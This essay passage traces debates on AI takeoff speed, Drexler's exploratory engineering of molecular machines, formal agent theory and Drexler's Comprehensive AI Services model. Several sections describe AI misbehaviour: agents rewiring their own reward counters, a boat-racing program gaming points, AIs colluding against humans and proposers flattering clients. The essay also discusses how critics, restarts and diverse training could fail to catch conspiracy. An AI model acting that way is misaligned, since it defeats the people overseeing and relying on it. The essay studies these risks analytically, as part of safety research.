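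Hanson compared a mind to a city. New York might work better if someone redesigned it from scratch, but its parts depend on one another in so many ways that nobody knows enough to do it. Cities therefore improve piece by piece. Unless someone found a theory of intelligence that allowed huge gains all at once, he expected minds to improve in the same way.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the tone of their posts suggests. Hanson listed conditions that let one competitor beat the rest by a wide margin. For example, success might depend on a few crucial design choices, or competitors might be unable to copy each other. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added some conditions of his own, most importantly how quickly a competitor can use its results to produce more results. They disagreed about how strong each condition would be for AI.

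Yudkowsky also tested his view on nanotechnology, which he considered the easier case. He could imagine it arriving gradually, because factories might make a quarter of their own parts, then half, then nearly all, while rival countries kept pace. But he then imagined someone learning to copy human researchers into nanocomputers that ran them 10,000 times as fast as a brain. A team with one day's lead could do a year of research in the first hour and use some of it to speed the researchers up further. He didn't believe this would happen, but used it to argue that races become less stable as competitors bring more of their production and research in-house.

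Hanson accepted part of this. He thought emulations, his term for copied brains, were the largest disruption he could foresee, and that one group could gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough when computers were already cheap. He objected to treating this as a war, because people who expect a total war stop cooperating and so bring one about. That is a good reason to be careful in public, but it doesn't affect how large the lead would be.

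If Hanson is right that growth will be shared, many AIs will exist and none will rule the others. That would not be enough to keep people safe if, as Yudkowsky warned might happen, several AIs with bad goals advanced together, reached a compromise among themselves and left humanity out of it.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) looked for a better way to settle the dispute. He proposed that each side write down a curve showing how much extra ability a given investment of thought brings, so that historical evidence could prove the curve wrong.

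### Hall's moral machines

Hall's session in May 2000 was titled "Machine Rights", but his notes were about whether people could build machines at least as ethical as themselves. He wrote that creating "hyperintelligent superhuman sociopaths" would be blatantly stupid.

Hall didn't trust fixed rules. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had given his robots three laws that put human welfare ahead of their own. By the end of the series, according to Hall, Asimov had realised that truly intelligent robots would reinterpret the laws and find loopholes. Companies hire the cleverest people they can to get around tax laws, and Hall thought it silly to expect better of a superhuman machine. The same objection applies to Moravec's plan, as Hall described it, to support people by taxing the robots that had surpassed them.

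Hall wanted to give machines a sense of right and wrong, so that they would see for themselves that what people called right really was better, rather than follow rules people had written for their own advantage. He admitted that philosophers couldn't agree on what ethics is. He wrote that people were having great trouble programming language into machines even though they thought they understood it, so morality looked harder still. He mentioned a new theory of moral knowledge that might help.

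Machines have since learned to use language from enormous numbers of examples, although linguists still disagree about how language works. Perhaps machines can learn morality in a similar way. But a machine can describe good conduct without caring about it, and Hall asked separately whether people could make machines want to do the right thing.

Hall's view resembles the one Yudkowsky published a year later in *Creating Friendly AI*. Both distrusted fixed rules and wanted a machine that could overcome its makers' mistakes. Yudkowsky was concerned with the first AI to improve itself, whose goals might decide everything afterwards. Hall's notes are about machines in general, which would be subject to something like the laws and taxes that apply to companies. There is no evidence that either man took the idea from the other. They were on the programmes of successive Foresight gatherings, so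 they may have discussed it.

Hall's book *Beyond AI* (2007) argues that a self-improving AI would do better by trading with others than by working alone. If an AI were better than any company at designing both software and chips, but its advantage were much larger in software, its time would be better spent on software. It should therefore sell software and buy chips. It would then depend on its suppliers, and they would share in its progress. Hall had already leaned toward markets in 2000, when he recommended one in tested parts of designs for machines too complicated for anyone to design from nothing.

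Hall's argument is sound as long as the AI has to pay for what it wants. If it can take the chips, or make enough copies of itself to do every job, it has no reason to trade. Trade might not slow it down either, since an AI with customers worldwide could buy computing power faster than one working in secret. The argument therefore depends on other people or machines being strong enough to enforce property rights, which Foresight's later strategy for a world of many powers is meant to provide.

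### Which predictions look better now

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several, and that progress in AI was unlikely to be "lumpy" enough to bring it about without much warning. A century looks far too long, since AI systems can now do research-level mathematics.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how people would build today's AI systems. Hanson admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write millions of pieces of common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky said in 1998 that Cyc had failed, and he was right that knowledge typed in by people wouldn't produce intelligence. But he expected a small team with a brilliant design to succeed, and the systems that worked needed vast amounts of text and computing power. The basic method fits on a page, but making it work well has taken thousands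 of people and many small improvements, as Hanson would have predicted.

Hanson's claim that progress would be shared has also held up well so far. Several companies in the United States and China build systems of similar ability, and rivals have often matched a new system within months. The companies hire each other's staff, use each other's published ideas and depend on the same few chipmakers. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about what happens once AI does most of the research itself, so this evidence doesn't refute it.

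AI already writes much of the code at the companies that develop it, so the feedback Yudkowsky described has begun. Its strength is harder to judge, and the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of it. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast. If AI does half the work instantly, research goes only twice as fast. At 90 percent it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008, when he wrote that automating one operation brings only a marginal gain while people still control many of the others. Gains could therefore stay modest for a long time and then accelerate suddenly near the end, if the last human tasks turn out to be easy to automate. If some of them remain, such as waiting for experiments or building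 chip factories, they will limit how fast research can go.

Faster progress doesn't settle the question either, because companies also spend more on computers every year. A better test would hold computing power and staff constant and check whether each equal improvement takes less time than the one before, which amounts to measuring *g* in Hanson's model. Even then, the result would apply to the whole industry. Showing that one project could leave the others behind would require evidence that the leader's advantage grows from one round of improvement to the next.

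## Exploratory engineering, from molecular machines to superintelligence

In the Overcoming Bias review where Hanson rejected a sudden arrival of nanotechnology, he accepted most of Drexler's physics and thought little in *Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical book, was "likely to be very wrong". But he pointed out that the physics would be equally consistent with developing the technology in a few centuries or in several millennia.

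Drexler had designed his method to keep those two questions apart. He calls it exploratory engineering, which means working out, with wide safety margins, what known physical law permits people to build before anyone can build it. Writers on AI safety later borrowed the method by name, and Nick Bostrom used an argument of the same form about superintelligence.

### What Drexler allowed himself to claim

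In 1991 Drexler described the approach in an essay, "Exploring future technologies", and applied it at length in his MIT thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*. The thesis grew into *Nanosystems*, where he added an appendix on method and used the name "theoretical applied science". On Nanotechnology Now, Chris Phoenix explained the appendix as a bridge between science and engineering. Scientists test theories, engineers rely on the ones that have become dependable, and exploratory engineers apply those dependable theories to things nobody can make yet.

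Drexler's favourite precedent is the rocket. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes his point that people understood the physics of rocket propulsion early in the twentieth century, when nobody had the metalworking skill to build a large rocket. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky could still calculate what one would do. A rocket that expels burnt hydrogen and oxygen at 4.4 kilometres a second and must gain about 9.4 kilometres a second to reach orbit has to start out e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, times as heavy as it ends up. This result doesn't depend on the shape of the fuel pumps, and nobody could have used it to predict that the first satellite would launch in 1957.

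In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (2013), Drexler explained that he deliberately left out unknown or poorly understood phenomena. He also chose designs that were easy to analyse over designs that were easy to make. Proteins are easier to make today, but their folding depends on a delicate balance of energies, so predictions about them are fragile. Stiff, diamond-like structures are among the easiest to calculate, though they are also among the hardest to make. Ralph Merkle made a similar choice in *A Proposed Metabolism for a Hydrocarbon Assembler* (1997), where he proposed an assembler that could make only stiff hydrocarbons instead of a general one.

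The result is a lower bound, because if a cautious design made of second-rate parts would work, the best possible design would work at least as well. A review of *Radical Abundance* on Fourmilab, the website of early Foresight supporter John Walker, divides the landscape of feasibility into what people have already built, what physical law forbids, and the area in between, which Drexler explores.

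In a reply to Hanson that Overcoming Bias printed, Drexler wrote that he was careful to speak "in terms of potential rather than prediction" and didn't recall saying when any of it would happen. Hanson answered that Drexler relied on a sudden revolution when he wrote about the social consequences, even where he had only called it possible. Drexler did sometimes discuss timing. *Nanosystems* has a section on development time, and by early 2015 he and Phoenix had told Open Philanthropy that a version powerful enough to be dangerous might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on the route. That investment never came, so nobody can test the forecast.

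Enthusiasts were even less careful. *Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay on computer scientist Nick Szabo's website, complained that some people's "false optimism" about early assemblers distracted from the real value of Drexler's work.

### The wobble of a molecular arm

Heat makes every small object jiggle, so a molecular arm can never hold its tip quite still. A short calculation shows whether it can still put a molecule in the right place.

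Treat the arm as a spring. Its stiffness, *k*ₛ, is the force needed to push the tip sideways by a given distance, and the energy stored in a push of distance *x* is ½*k*ₛ*x*². At temperature *T*, heat gives such a spring an average energy of ½*kT* in each direction, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Setting the two equal gives the typical wobble:

σ = √(*kT*/*k*ₛ)

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, *kT* is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is the square root of 4.1 × 10⁻²², or 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres (0.02 nanometres). A carbon-carbon bond is about 0.15 nanometres long, so the arm's usual error is roughly a seventh of the bond's length.

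A rare large wobble could still put a molecule in the wrong place. If the tip moves equally easily in both sideways directions, the chance of finding it at least a distance *a* from its target is exp(−*k*ₛ*a*²/2*kT*). Drexler took 0.15 nanometres as a typical tolerance, which gives these figures at 300 kelvin:

| Stiffness (N/m) | Typical wobble (nm) | Chance of being 0.15 nm or more off |
|---|---|---|
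| 20 | 0.014 | 3 in 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 0.020 | 2 in 10¹² |
| 5 | 0.029 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 2.5 | 0.041 | 1 in 900 |

Drexler's figures agree with the top row. He wrote that careful design can typically keep the stiffness above 20 newtons per metre and the wobble below 0.014 nanometres. The arm he designed for *Nanosystems* is slightly stiffer. Robert Freitas described it in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* as up to 100 nanometres long and about 35 wide, with some four million atoms and a stiffness of about 25 newtons per metre. Drexler's example error rate was one in 10¹⁵, hundreds of millions of times higher than the formula gives for a stiffness of 20, which leaves a large margin for errors the formula ignores.

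The margin protects some conclusions better than others. If the real stiffness is a quarter of the estimate, 2.5 instead of 10, the wobble only doubles. The tip still usually lands within a third of a bond length of its target, so the arm can aim at a single site. But the error rate rises by a factor of several hundred million. At the million operations a second Drexler proposed, the stiffer arm would make a mistake about once a week and the softer one about a thousand times a second.

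The arm's accuracy also depends on the stiffness of the tool it holds. In *Nanosystems* Drexler estimated that one tool for pulling off hydrogen atoms had a sideways stiffness of about 6 newtons per metre at its tip. Two springs in a row are softer than either alone, so on an arm with a stiffness of 25 the combined stiffness is about 5, with an error every half second. He proposed bracing the tool's base, which raised its estimated stiffness to 65 and the combined stiffness to 18, nearly eliminating the errors. Some parts can't be fixed this way. Freitas gave a stiffness of 0.1 for a soft contact with no chemical bond, and its wobble of 0.2 nanometres is longer than a bond.

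Such a margin covers errors in the quantities used in a calculation, but it can't cover an effect that everybody left out. Jacob Rintamaki, then at Stanford, checked the early chapters in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (2024) and found the mathematics of thermal wobble sound. He was more worried about friction, because he thought Drexler had been wrong to neglect how sliding surfaces deform each other at this scale. He expected this to affect mechanical computers built from sliding rods the most. In Drexler's favor, experimenters showed in 2004 that some surfaces slide over each other with almost no friction, as he had predicted.

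### Smalley and the reviewers

The best-known attack on the proposal came from Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist. Scientific American published his objections in September 2001, the same month as Drexler's own *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (2001). Smalley thought a molecular arm would have "sticky fingers", because an atom would stick to the tool and not come off, and "fat fingers", because there wasn't room around a reaction for all the fingers needed to control it.

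Smalley had made a version of this argument earlier, and members of the Extropians' list discussed it in December 1997. Eugene Leitl saw that it was about control rather than thermal wobble, which cooling would reduce. Many atoms move at once during a reaction, and the machine can directly control only a few of them. The calculation above therefore doesn't answer Smalley, however wide its margin.

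Drexler replied that experimenters had already placed single atoms, and that a tool needs only about three atoms at its tip, not ten. According to a review from FEE, a free-market think tank, he called the fat-finger objection a straw man because he had never proposed grasping atoms with pincers. Drexler sent Smalley two more letters, and Chemical & Engineering News printed a final exchange between them in 2003. In it, Smalley accused Drexler of scaring children, and Drexler asked for research on whole systems.

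Smalley had the harder claim to defend, because he had to rule out every possible tool and reaction, while Drexler needed only one set that worked. In 2003 a Japanese group used the tip of an atomic force microscope, which probes a surface with a fine needle, to pick up single silicon atoms and put them back. This counts against the claim that atoms can never be placed individually. But the group worked at 78 kelvin, where the thermal wobble is half as large as at room temperature, and it moved atoms one at a time. Rintamaki, who thinks Drexler won the debate, knew of no motor that anyone had built this way.

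Drexler's other evidence is living cells. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, positions reactive molecules in a programmed order. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, on his blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones accepted that cells prove machines can work at the scale of single molecules. He argued elsewhere that cells don't prove Drexler's version is possible, because their machines are floppy, work in water and depend on random jostling, while Drexler's are stiff and would have to resist the jostling.

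The US National Research Council examined the proposal in 2006, after Congress asked for a review of the federal nanotechnology programme. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee spent four pages on it and named no specific error in Drexler's calculations. But the committee declined to rely on them, and found them hard to judge because they were neither ordinary science nor ordinary engineering. It concluded that the eventual range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments. The table shows one reason for the committee's caution, since an error rate can change a millionfold when the stiffness is off by a factor of two. When Drexler summarised his case in 2013, he mentioned the Academy's review but not that it was inconclusive.

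Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive in 2004, saying it had seen no evidence in peer-reviewed journals that such machines were possible. But it gave the subject only two pages and relied on the Smalley exchange, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and George Whitesides's opinion. Open Philanthropy's 2015 review was also brief and drew mainly on conversations with five people, one of them Drexler. Nick Beckstead, who wrote it, disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford. Most of those interviewed thought some form of the technology was feasible in principle, and Beckstead knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation.

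After two decades, the reviewers had neither refuted the argument nor accepted it. People accept a lower bound if they already trust every theory it depends on, and chemists and physicists trusted different theories.

### Ideal agents in place of machines

By January 2010, LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* had introduced readers of Yudkowsky's site to Drexler's method and linked to one of his essays. The entry recommended the method as a way to show that capabilities that seem absurd may be achievable, and referred readers to cryonics and the intelligence explosion.

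The method entered the computer science literature four years later, when *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) proposed using it to foresee dangers in AI. Luke Muehlhauser was then the director of MIRI, and Bill Hibbard had attacked the institute's approach in 2003. As MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced, the article appeared in Communications of the ACM, which computer scientists in every specialty read. It cites both Drexler's essay and *Nanosystems*, and these citations document a link between the two fields.

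Muehlhauser and Hibbard argued that AI engineers had two main ways to make a system safe, testing it and proving things about its code, and that both require a particular system. They wanted to study whole classes of future systems by their mathematical form, which they admitted pushed exploratory engineering "a bit beyond Drexler's original definition".

Their main example was AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It considers every world that a computer program could describe. It starts by giving simpler worlds more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. It drops or downgrades worlds that don't match what it observes. Then it works out how every possible sequence of actions would turn out in the remaining worlds and picks the sequence with the highest expected reward.

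No computer could run AIXI, because it would need infinite computing power. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore excluded it, as Drexler's rules require, and used versions that need only finite computation. But a finite computation can still be too large to carry out. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs a thousand bits long, and only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. These agents have only a definition, without the size, mass and list of parts that Drexler gave for his arm. A much cruder approximation of AIXI has learned to play Pac-Man.

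The most striking result Muehlhauser and Hibbard reported was by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who proved in 2011 that several kinds of ideal agent would seize control of their own inputs. An example made up for this report shows the reasoning. Suppose an agent earns 0.7 points a minute by doing its job, but could spend ten minutes rewiring its score counter and then earn 1 point a minute for ever. After *n* minutes, honest work has earned 0.7*n* points and rewiring has earned *n* − 10, which is more once *n* exceeds about 33. An agent that knows about the option, looks further ahead than that and cares only about points will rewire the counter. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compared this to the rats in 1950s experiments that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and stopped eating.

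The same kind of analysis suggested remedies. Ring and Orseau found that some agents resist the trap, such as one that seeks knowledge instead of reward. Hibbard showed in 2012 that an agent avoids it if the agent has some advance knowledge of its environment and values the state of the world, as represented in its own model, rather than a signal. If such an agent is told to keep a room warm, it gains nothing by holding a match under the thermometer. Daniel Dewey expected an agent that depends on people for its rewards to try to replace them with something more reliable, and proposed agents that treat rewards as evidence of what people want. Orseau and Ring also found that if the environment can tamper with an agent's memory, a very simple agent that acts at random can sometimes do better than the most intelligent agent that doesn't act at random.

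### Bostrom's comparison of brains and chips

Bostrom's argument about hardware in *Superintelligence*, published the same year, is closer to Drexler's rules. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres a second, while computers can send signals as light, at up to 300 million. A computer can also be as big as a building, because it doesn't have to fit inside a skull.

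The speed of signals also limits how large a mind can be and still work as one. Suppose a signal must be able to travel between any two parts and back within a hundredth of a second. At 120 metres a second, the parts can be at most 60 centimetres apart. At the speed of light, they can be 1,500 kilometres apart.

These figures come from existing chips and measured nerves, so they need even less speculation than Drexler's arm. But a machine might think less than ten million times faster than a brain, because a neuron combines thousands of signals each time it fires, while a single circuit on a chip does one small step per cycle. Comparing total operations per second gives a fairer bound. The higher estimates for a brain from Bostrom's Foresight session started at 10¹⁷ operations a second, and supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. Using the 10¹⁷ figure, such a machine could run a human-level program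 at ten times human speed if it lost no capacity to moving data, or at human speed if it used a tenth of its capacity.

At the 10²¹ instructions a second that Yudkowsky quoted in 2001, one of Drexler's nanocomputers could run 10,000 such minds. *Nanosystems* estimates 10¹⁶ instructions a second per watt, so each mind would use 10 watts, less than a brain does. Even if the estimates together are a thousand times too optimistic, the computer could still run ten minds.

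Memory gives a similar result. Bostrom cited an estimate that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. That may be far too low, because it counts what people can show they remember and leaves out skills. But even a thousand times as much would fit on a phone.

All these bounds concern hardware. They describe how fast a program as capable as a person could run if somebody had one. Brains show that about 20 watts of the right activity is enough for human intelligence, but they don't supply the program. Speed doesn't guarantee insight either. Vinge had asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind would reach a single human insight if it ran fast enough to live a thousand years. It is safe to conclude that physics doesn't limit intelligence to the human level, but this doesn't predict whether or when machines will exceed it.

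### What a machine will want

The frightening claims about superintelligence concern its goals. The economist Caplan (2016) answered a list of these claims that Yudkowsky had sent him. Two are familiar from the dispute over Minsky's example: intelligence can serve any goal, and a machine may use people as raw material without hating them. Caplan agreed that AIs aren't automatically nice and found the rest of the first claim too full of jargon to judge.

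Yudkowsky's first claim, like Drexler's, is that something could be built, in this case a clever machine with a given bad goal. One design would be enough to prove it. No physical law supports the claim, but simple programs with every sort of goal already exist, and no one has found a reason why making them more intelligent would correct a bad goal. His second claim is about what many machines with different goals would tend to do, and Drexler's approach doesn't work for it. An exploratory engineer chooses the design and can pick one with wide margins, but someone predicting how future AI systems will behave has to cover designs that other people will choose, mostly for profit and never for ease of analysis.

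Drexler left a margin of safety by assuming that his machines would perform badly, while Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI*, did so by assuming that an AI would be enormously powerful, because that assumption exposes a flawed design. Assuming the worst is sensible for an engineer who has to prevent a disaster, but it is not evidence that the worst will happen. Readers of such arguments can easily lose track of which assumptions are worst cases and which are predictions.

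Defenders of this work, now called agent foundations, accept part of the criticism. *My research agenda in agent foundations* concedes that the formal foundations are still lacking. The hope is to do for agents what Newton did for moving bodies, so that people can calculate how agents will act. *Agent foundations*, a companion defence, argues that agents are a real phenomenon that can occur in any material, so mathematics may be a better way to study them than laboratory work.

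Some laws of this kind do exist. The discussion of Yudkowsky's 2008 post *What I Think, If Not Why* appeals to how "lawful" intelligence is, and probability theory is the best example. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink, three pennies poorer. A machine that keeps losing money this way has a reason to become consistent. But a consistent machine may have any goal, so such laws describe only how an agent pursues its goal. Experiments are needed to determine whether AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text come close to consistency.

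The defenders' remaining reply is that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist. In *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a critic accepts this but maintains that today's systems are still informative. The critic distrusts claims about every possible mind and would rather find out what sort of superintelligence people are actually heading towards. Dewey seems to have moved some way in this direction. He later led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, and the organisation said it had strong reservations about MIRI's research even as it funded some of it.

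Experiments have already borne out part of the 2014 paper. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. It scored about 20 percent more than human players. The program pursued points at the expense of what its makers wanted, as the theory of reward-seeking agents would suggest. It could not reach the score counter itself, so testing Ring and Orseau's stronger result requires a system that can tamper with its own reward and has to learn that it can.

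## Eric Drexler at Oxford and his case for AI as services

Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard borrowed Drexler's method to study ideal agents. Drexler, who was in Oxford by then, came to think that this starting point was too narrow. He argued that an agent is only one of the things people could build with advanced AI, and that they could get nearly everything they want from AI without building a dangerous agent.

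### A post under Bostrom

On 10 November 2011, Drexler gave an inaugural lecture in Oxford on what physics reveals about the future of nanotechnology. He was an academic visitor at the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Inaugural Lecture* (2011). The school set up the programme that year and funded it until 2015 (Oxford Martin School, *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*).

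Nick Bostrom directed the programme. In 2005 he had also founded the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to humanity's long-term future. European Forum Alpbach's *Nick Bostrom*, a speaker's biography, lists both roles. Eleven years after Bostrom took notes for a session at a Foresight gathering, Drexler, Foresight's co-founder, held a post in his programme. The post is a documented link, but it doesn't show that the gathering led to Drexler's appointment. Futurists had known Drexler's name since 1986, and Bostrom could have invited him without going to Palo Alto.

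Drexler came to Oxford as an authority on nanotechnology and kept speaking about it there. Oxford Martin School's *Radical abundance* (2014) announces a talk on his latest book. That October, Nick Beckstead interviewed him about atomically precise manufacturing, according to *Eric Drexler, Academic Visitor, Oxford Martin Programme* (2014) from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Interesting Talks' *Nanotechnology* (2016) shows that by January 2016 he was a senior visiting fellow and still lecturing on nanotechnology. He later became a senior research fellow at Bostrom's institute.

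Drexler had presented his ideas on AI there on 4 December 2014, and his colleague Anders Sandberg suggested that he write a short summary. In the resulting paper, *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) dated his concern about AI to about 1977, when he began to study molecular technology. He also recalled a conversation from about 1990 in which Minsky, his doctoral supervisor, remarked that a baby learns language as a step towards getting a drink of water, and that a machine trying to play perfect chess might turn the resources of the universe into computers.

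The chess example has the same structure as one of Yudkowsky's two versions of what Minsky said in September 2000, the one in which the machine converts the solar system into computing matter. So Minsky probably did make that argument, and had probably been making it for ten years. But Drexler wrote down the example about 25 years after his conversation with Minsky, when Bostrom's book had already made such examples famous.

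Minsky also urged Drexler to write up a scheme for getting trustworthy answers from untrusted AI systems, but Drexler put it off for more than 25 years. He credited the scheme's early development to talks with Minsky and with Mark Miller, a programmer and his co-author on 1988 papers about running computer systems as markets.

### A learner that knows almost nothing

Drexler's 2015 paper assumes that AI systems can write better AI systems, that nobody understands how they work inside or has a full solution to controlling them, and that people insist on using them anyway. He wanted a way to get valuable work out of such systems without creating a superintelligent agent with plans of its own.

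Drexler noticed that people could ask an AI-improving system to make another AI smaller rather than smarter, provided the result could still learn anything. The shortest description that does the job is called the minimum description length, or MDL. A list of 50,000 words, at five letters a word and five bits a letter, takes more than a million bits. A learner doesn't need to carry the list, because it can pick up the vocabulary later. A system instructed to save space would therefore drop it, along with history, geography and any plan for acting in the world, since plans take up space too. The resulting AI would know almost nothing but would still be very good at learning.

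People would then teach each copy of this learner one subject and keep a record of what they had taught it. One copy might learn aerodynamics but nothing about politics. To stop knowledge from building up, they would restart each copy from the same saved state for every task. They could combine the specialists. In Drexler's example, a program that chats and sketches would deal with the customer, another would turn the conversation into a physical specification, and others would generate designs, test them in simulation and add the good ones to a catalogue. Only the program at the front would need to understand human language.

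Drexler conceded several weaknesses. It can be very hard to judge how much a clever learner could infer about the world from a sample of it. Parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination, and designing a circuit differs only in degree from planning a strategy. A hostile AI might hide its plans inside the parts that the learner needs. Drexler answered that people could go back to an earlier, harmless version and have the system rebuild those parts in a fresh, compact form. That works only if they can tell which earlier version was harmless.

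AI companies have largely done the opposite. They start from an empty network, as Drexler pointed out, but then train it on an enormous amount of human writing before specialising it. Nearly every copy of a leading model therefore contains a great deal of information about politics and psychology, whatever it is used for.

### Research as a collection of tasks

Drexler (2019) set out his larger project in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He described a model called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), which doesn't depend on withholding knowledge from AI. In this model, general ability comes from a great many services that each do a bounded task, and one of those services builds new ones. He had circulated the chapters as shared documents since December 2016, and he thanked Bostrom, Miller, Yudkowsky and Jaan Tallinn, among many others, for their questions and criticism.

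Drexler argued that AI progress could become extremely fast without any program changing itself, whereas most people who worried about I. J. Good's intelligence explosion pictured a single machine redesigning itself. AI research is a collection of human tasks, such as inventing training methods, writing tests, searching for better network designs and laying out chips. If AI can eventually do every kind of human work, it can do these tasks too, and people can hand them over one at a time. Each task that AI takes over speeds up the research, which then produces AI that can take over more tasks.

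This had already begun on a small scale. In 2017 researchers used learning algorithms to find better network designs and training rules, although people still had to define what the algorithms searched through.

A program that lays out chips doesn't need to know how to run a clinical trial or have goals for the future. Drexler concluded that a research system made up of such programs might produce a self-improving agent, but that the agent would have no natural place in it. He thought combining all the abilities in one machine would be harder and bring no advantage.

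In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, Drexler (2019) wrote that the "C" in CAIS, for "comprehensive", serves the same purpose as the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence). A city can supply a surgeon, a pilot and a translator although no resident is all three. Similarly, a set of services that can produce any new service on request is generally intelligent as a whole, even if none of its parts is.

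He also separated learning from competence. We call children intelligent because they learn well, and experts because they do their work well. People can't easily have one ability without the other, but software developers separate them all the time by training a program, freezing it and releasing it. Later versions learn from the combined records of every copy. Drexler's example was Tesla, which was then making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. No car has to learn anything on the road. If 100,000 cars pool their experience, and the developers correct each new kind of mistake as soon as one car makes it, any particular car has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the one to make it.

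### Goals that end

Bostrom claimed that intelligence can serve almost any goal. Drexler used this claim to narrow the warning that machines with very different goals would all protect themselves and seize resources. If intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve a short-term one. The only goal of Google's translation program was to translate the sentence it was given, and making it far more intelligent would not give it goals for later sentences. Seizing more computers would waste effort, and training that rewards efficiency would discourage it.

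This works only if the limits are complete. Even a task as modest-sounding as "Play the best possible game of chess" led Minsky's machine to consume the universe, because it doesn't limit time or resources. "Find the best move you can in one minute on this computer" limits both.

Drexler acknowledged that an economy of AI services would also tend towards survival and growth, because programs that serve people well get copied and companies buy more computers when business is good. He called these tendencies tropisms, the word for a plant's turning towards light, and denied that they amount to a will.

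Drexler's argument shows that developers who can choose a system's goals don't have to give it long-term ones, but it is much less clear that developers can choose those goals. OpenAI's boat-racing program had a short, bounded task and still pursued points instead of finishing the race. In his later essays, Drexler counts such failures, and even deceptive AI, among the real remaining risks, but he treats them as engineering and governance problems that high ability doesn't make inevitable. Many of his critics think solving those problems is the hard part of making AI safe.

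### Planning a railway

Drexler worked out the arrangement for engineering design and later extended it to large projects of any kind. If a government wanted a railway across an estuary, a conversational system would interview ministers, engineers and residents. It would also ask about things they forgot to mention, such as noise at night, using a model of what people usually object to. Another system would turn the answers into a specification with a length, capacity and budget.

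Several systems then propose competing routes. Others act as critics, one looking only for flood risks and another only for hidden costs. Simulations test the routes that survive. The ministers see a handful of options, with the price and dangers of each, and choose one or send them all back. Separate systems then carry out bounded jobs, such as ordering steel within a fixed budget, while others compare the work with the plan. If the ground is softer than expected, the ministers revise the plan.

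A proposer in this scheme might learn to flatter the ministers. Suppose route A is worth £10 billion to the country and has a 50 percent chance of approval if described honestly, while route B is worth £6 billion and has a 90 percent chance if described slickly. If the proposer earns credit for the results it brings about, its expected credit is 5 for A and 5.4 for B, so it promotes B. Drexler suggested giving credit for how good a plan would be if the client adopted it. A then scores 10 and B scores 6 whatever their chances of approval, so the proposer gains nothing from persuasion. Someone still has to estimate a railway's value before it is built, so the result is only as good as the critics and simulations. Drexler also expected that companies competing for customers might keep selling them advice that pleases rather than helps.

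The systems might also conspire against the people using them, but Drexler thought designers could prevent this fairly easily. Conspiracy is easiest among a few similar parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. Designers can use many systems with different training and give the critics opposing goals. They can also restart each system from a fixed state, so that it can't remember a bargain. A single critic that reports a conspiracy can then stop it.

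This depends heavily on the critics being different. If each one misses a dangerous flaw one time in five, and they fail independently, ten of them will all miss it about one time in ten million. But if there is a one in 50 chance that their shared training has left all ten blind to that kind of flaw, they will all miss it at least one time in 50.

### How much rests on known methods

Drexler offered the services model both as a description of how developers already worked and as advice to continue. He built it from familiar practices, such as making complex software out of separate parts that people can test and replace. This resembles his exploratory engineering of molecular machines, which relied on physical laws, but no comparable law predicts how capable a collection of AI services will become. He assumed that AI can eventually do every human task, and made a strong case that, if so,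 nobody needs a self-improving agent to get there. He also claimed that such agents offer "no compelling value", which is a prediction about what companies, armies and enthusiasts will want.

He did estimate how much hardware it would take to match a human brain. He took tasks that programs already did about as well as people, such as recognising images, and estimated what fraction of a machine running 10¹⁵ operations a second each program needed to keep up with a person. Then he estimated what fraction of the brain does similar work. If a program needs a thousandth of the machine and the brain uses a hundredth of itself, the whole machine has the capacity of ten brains. His comparisons gave ratios between 10 and 1,000, so he concluded that a machine of that size probably matches or exceeds a brain. He admitted that the fraction of the brain each task uses is uncertain and hard even to define.

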